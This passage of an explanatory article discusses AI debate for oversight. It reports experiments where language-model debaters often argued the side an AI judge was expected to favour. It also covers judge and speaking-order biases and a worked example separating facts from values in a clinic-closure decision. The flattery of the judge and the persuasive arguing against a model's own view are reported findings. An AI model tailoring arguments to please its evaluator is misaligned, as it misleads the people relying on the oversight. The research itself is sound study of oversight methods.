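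When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's view, the model often argued the judge's side instead. Yet models won more often when they argued for the view they had first expressed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Puzzlingly, when another AI model compared individual arguments, it rated those that contradicted the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

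The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared the debaters' views. If they tended to favour the same answers, debaters would win more often when arguing for their own views, whether or not sincerity made them more persuasive. When both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time, even though the debaters changed and swapped sides. With a single adviser, it chose the same answer 77.7% of the time, although each adviser argued for both answers in turn. A judge who always followed the adviser would have done so 50% of the time.

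Speaking order mattered too. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance in nearly all pairings. Researchers could detect this bias without an answer key because each model had a turn speaking second.

But without correct answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate improved the judge's moral verdicts. It also had no human judges, who may respond differently to moral arguments. When Carro and colleagues later tested people, they went back to using factual claims.

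### Separating facts from values

Splitting a value question into factual and evaluative parts makes some of it easier to check. Suppose closing the clinic would save $400,000 a year, but 12 patients would each have to make three four-hour round trips a week for dialysis. They would travel 7,488 hours a year in total, so the town would save about $53 per hour of travel. An AI system can't win the residents over with an invented saving if someone has checked the accounts, and an opponent can correct a wrong travel time.

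The residents still have to decide whether it is acceptable to make a sick person travel an hour to save the town $53. They can test their answer by asking whether they would make the same trade if a relative needed the dialysis, or if the town spent the money on something else.

But someone also chose which facts to include. The $53 figure leaves out patients who might skip treatment because of the journey and people who might need the clinic in future. A debate lets the other side add what is missing, but the residents must still decide which additions matter. Some words, such as "adequate" in "adequate access", also mix facts with values.

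A proof checker such as Lean could help with the last step. If the residents wrote down their facts and the weight they gave to each consideration, Lean could verify that closing the clinic followed from them. The residents would still have to choose the weights, because Lean would accept a proof for closing the clinic under one set of weights and a proof for keeping it open under another.
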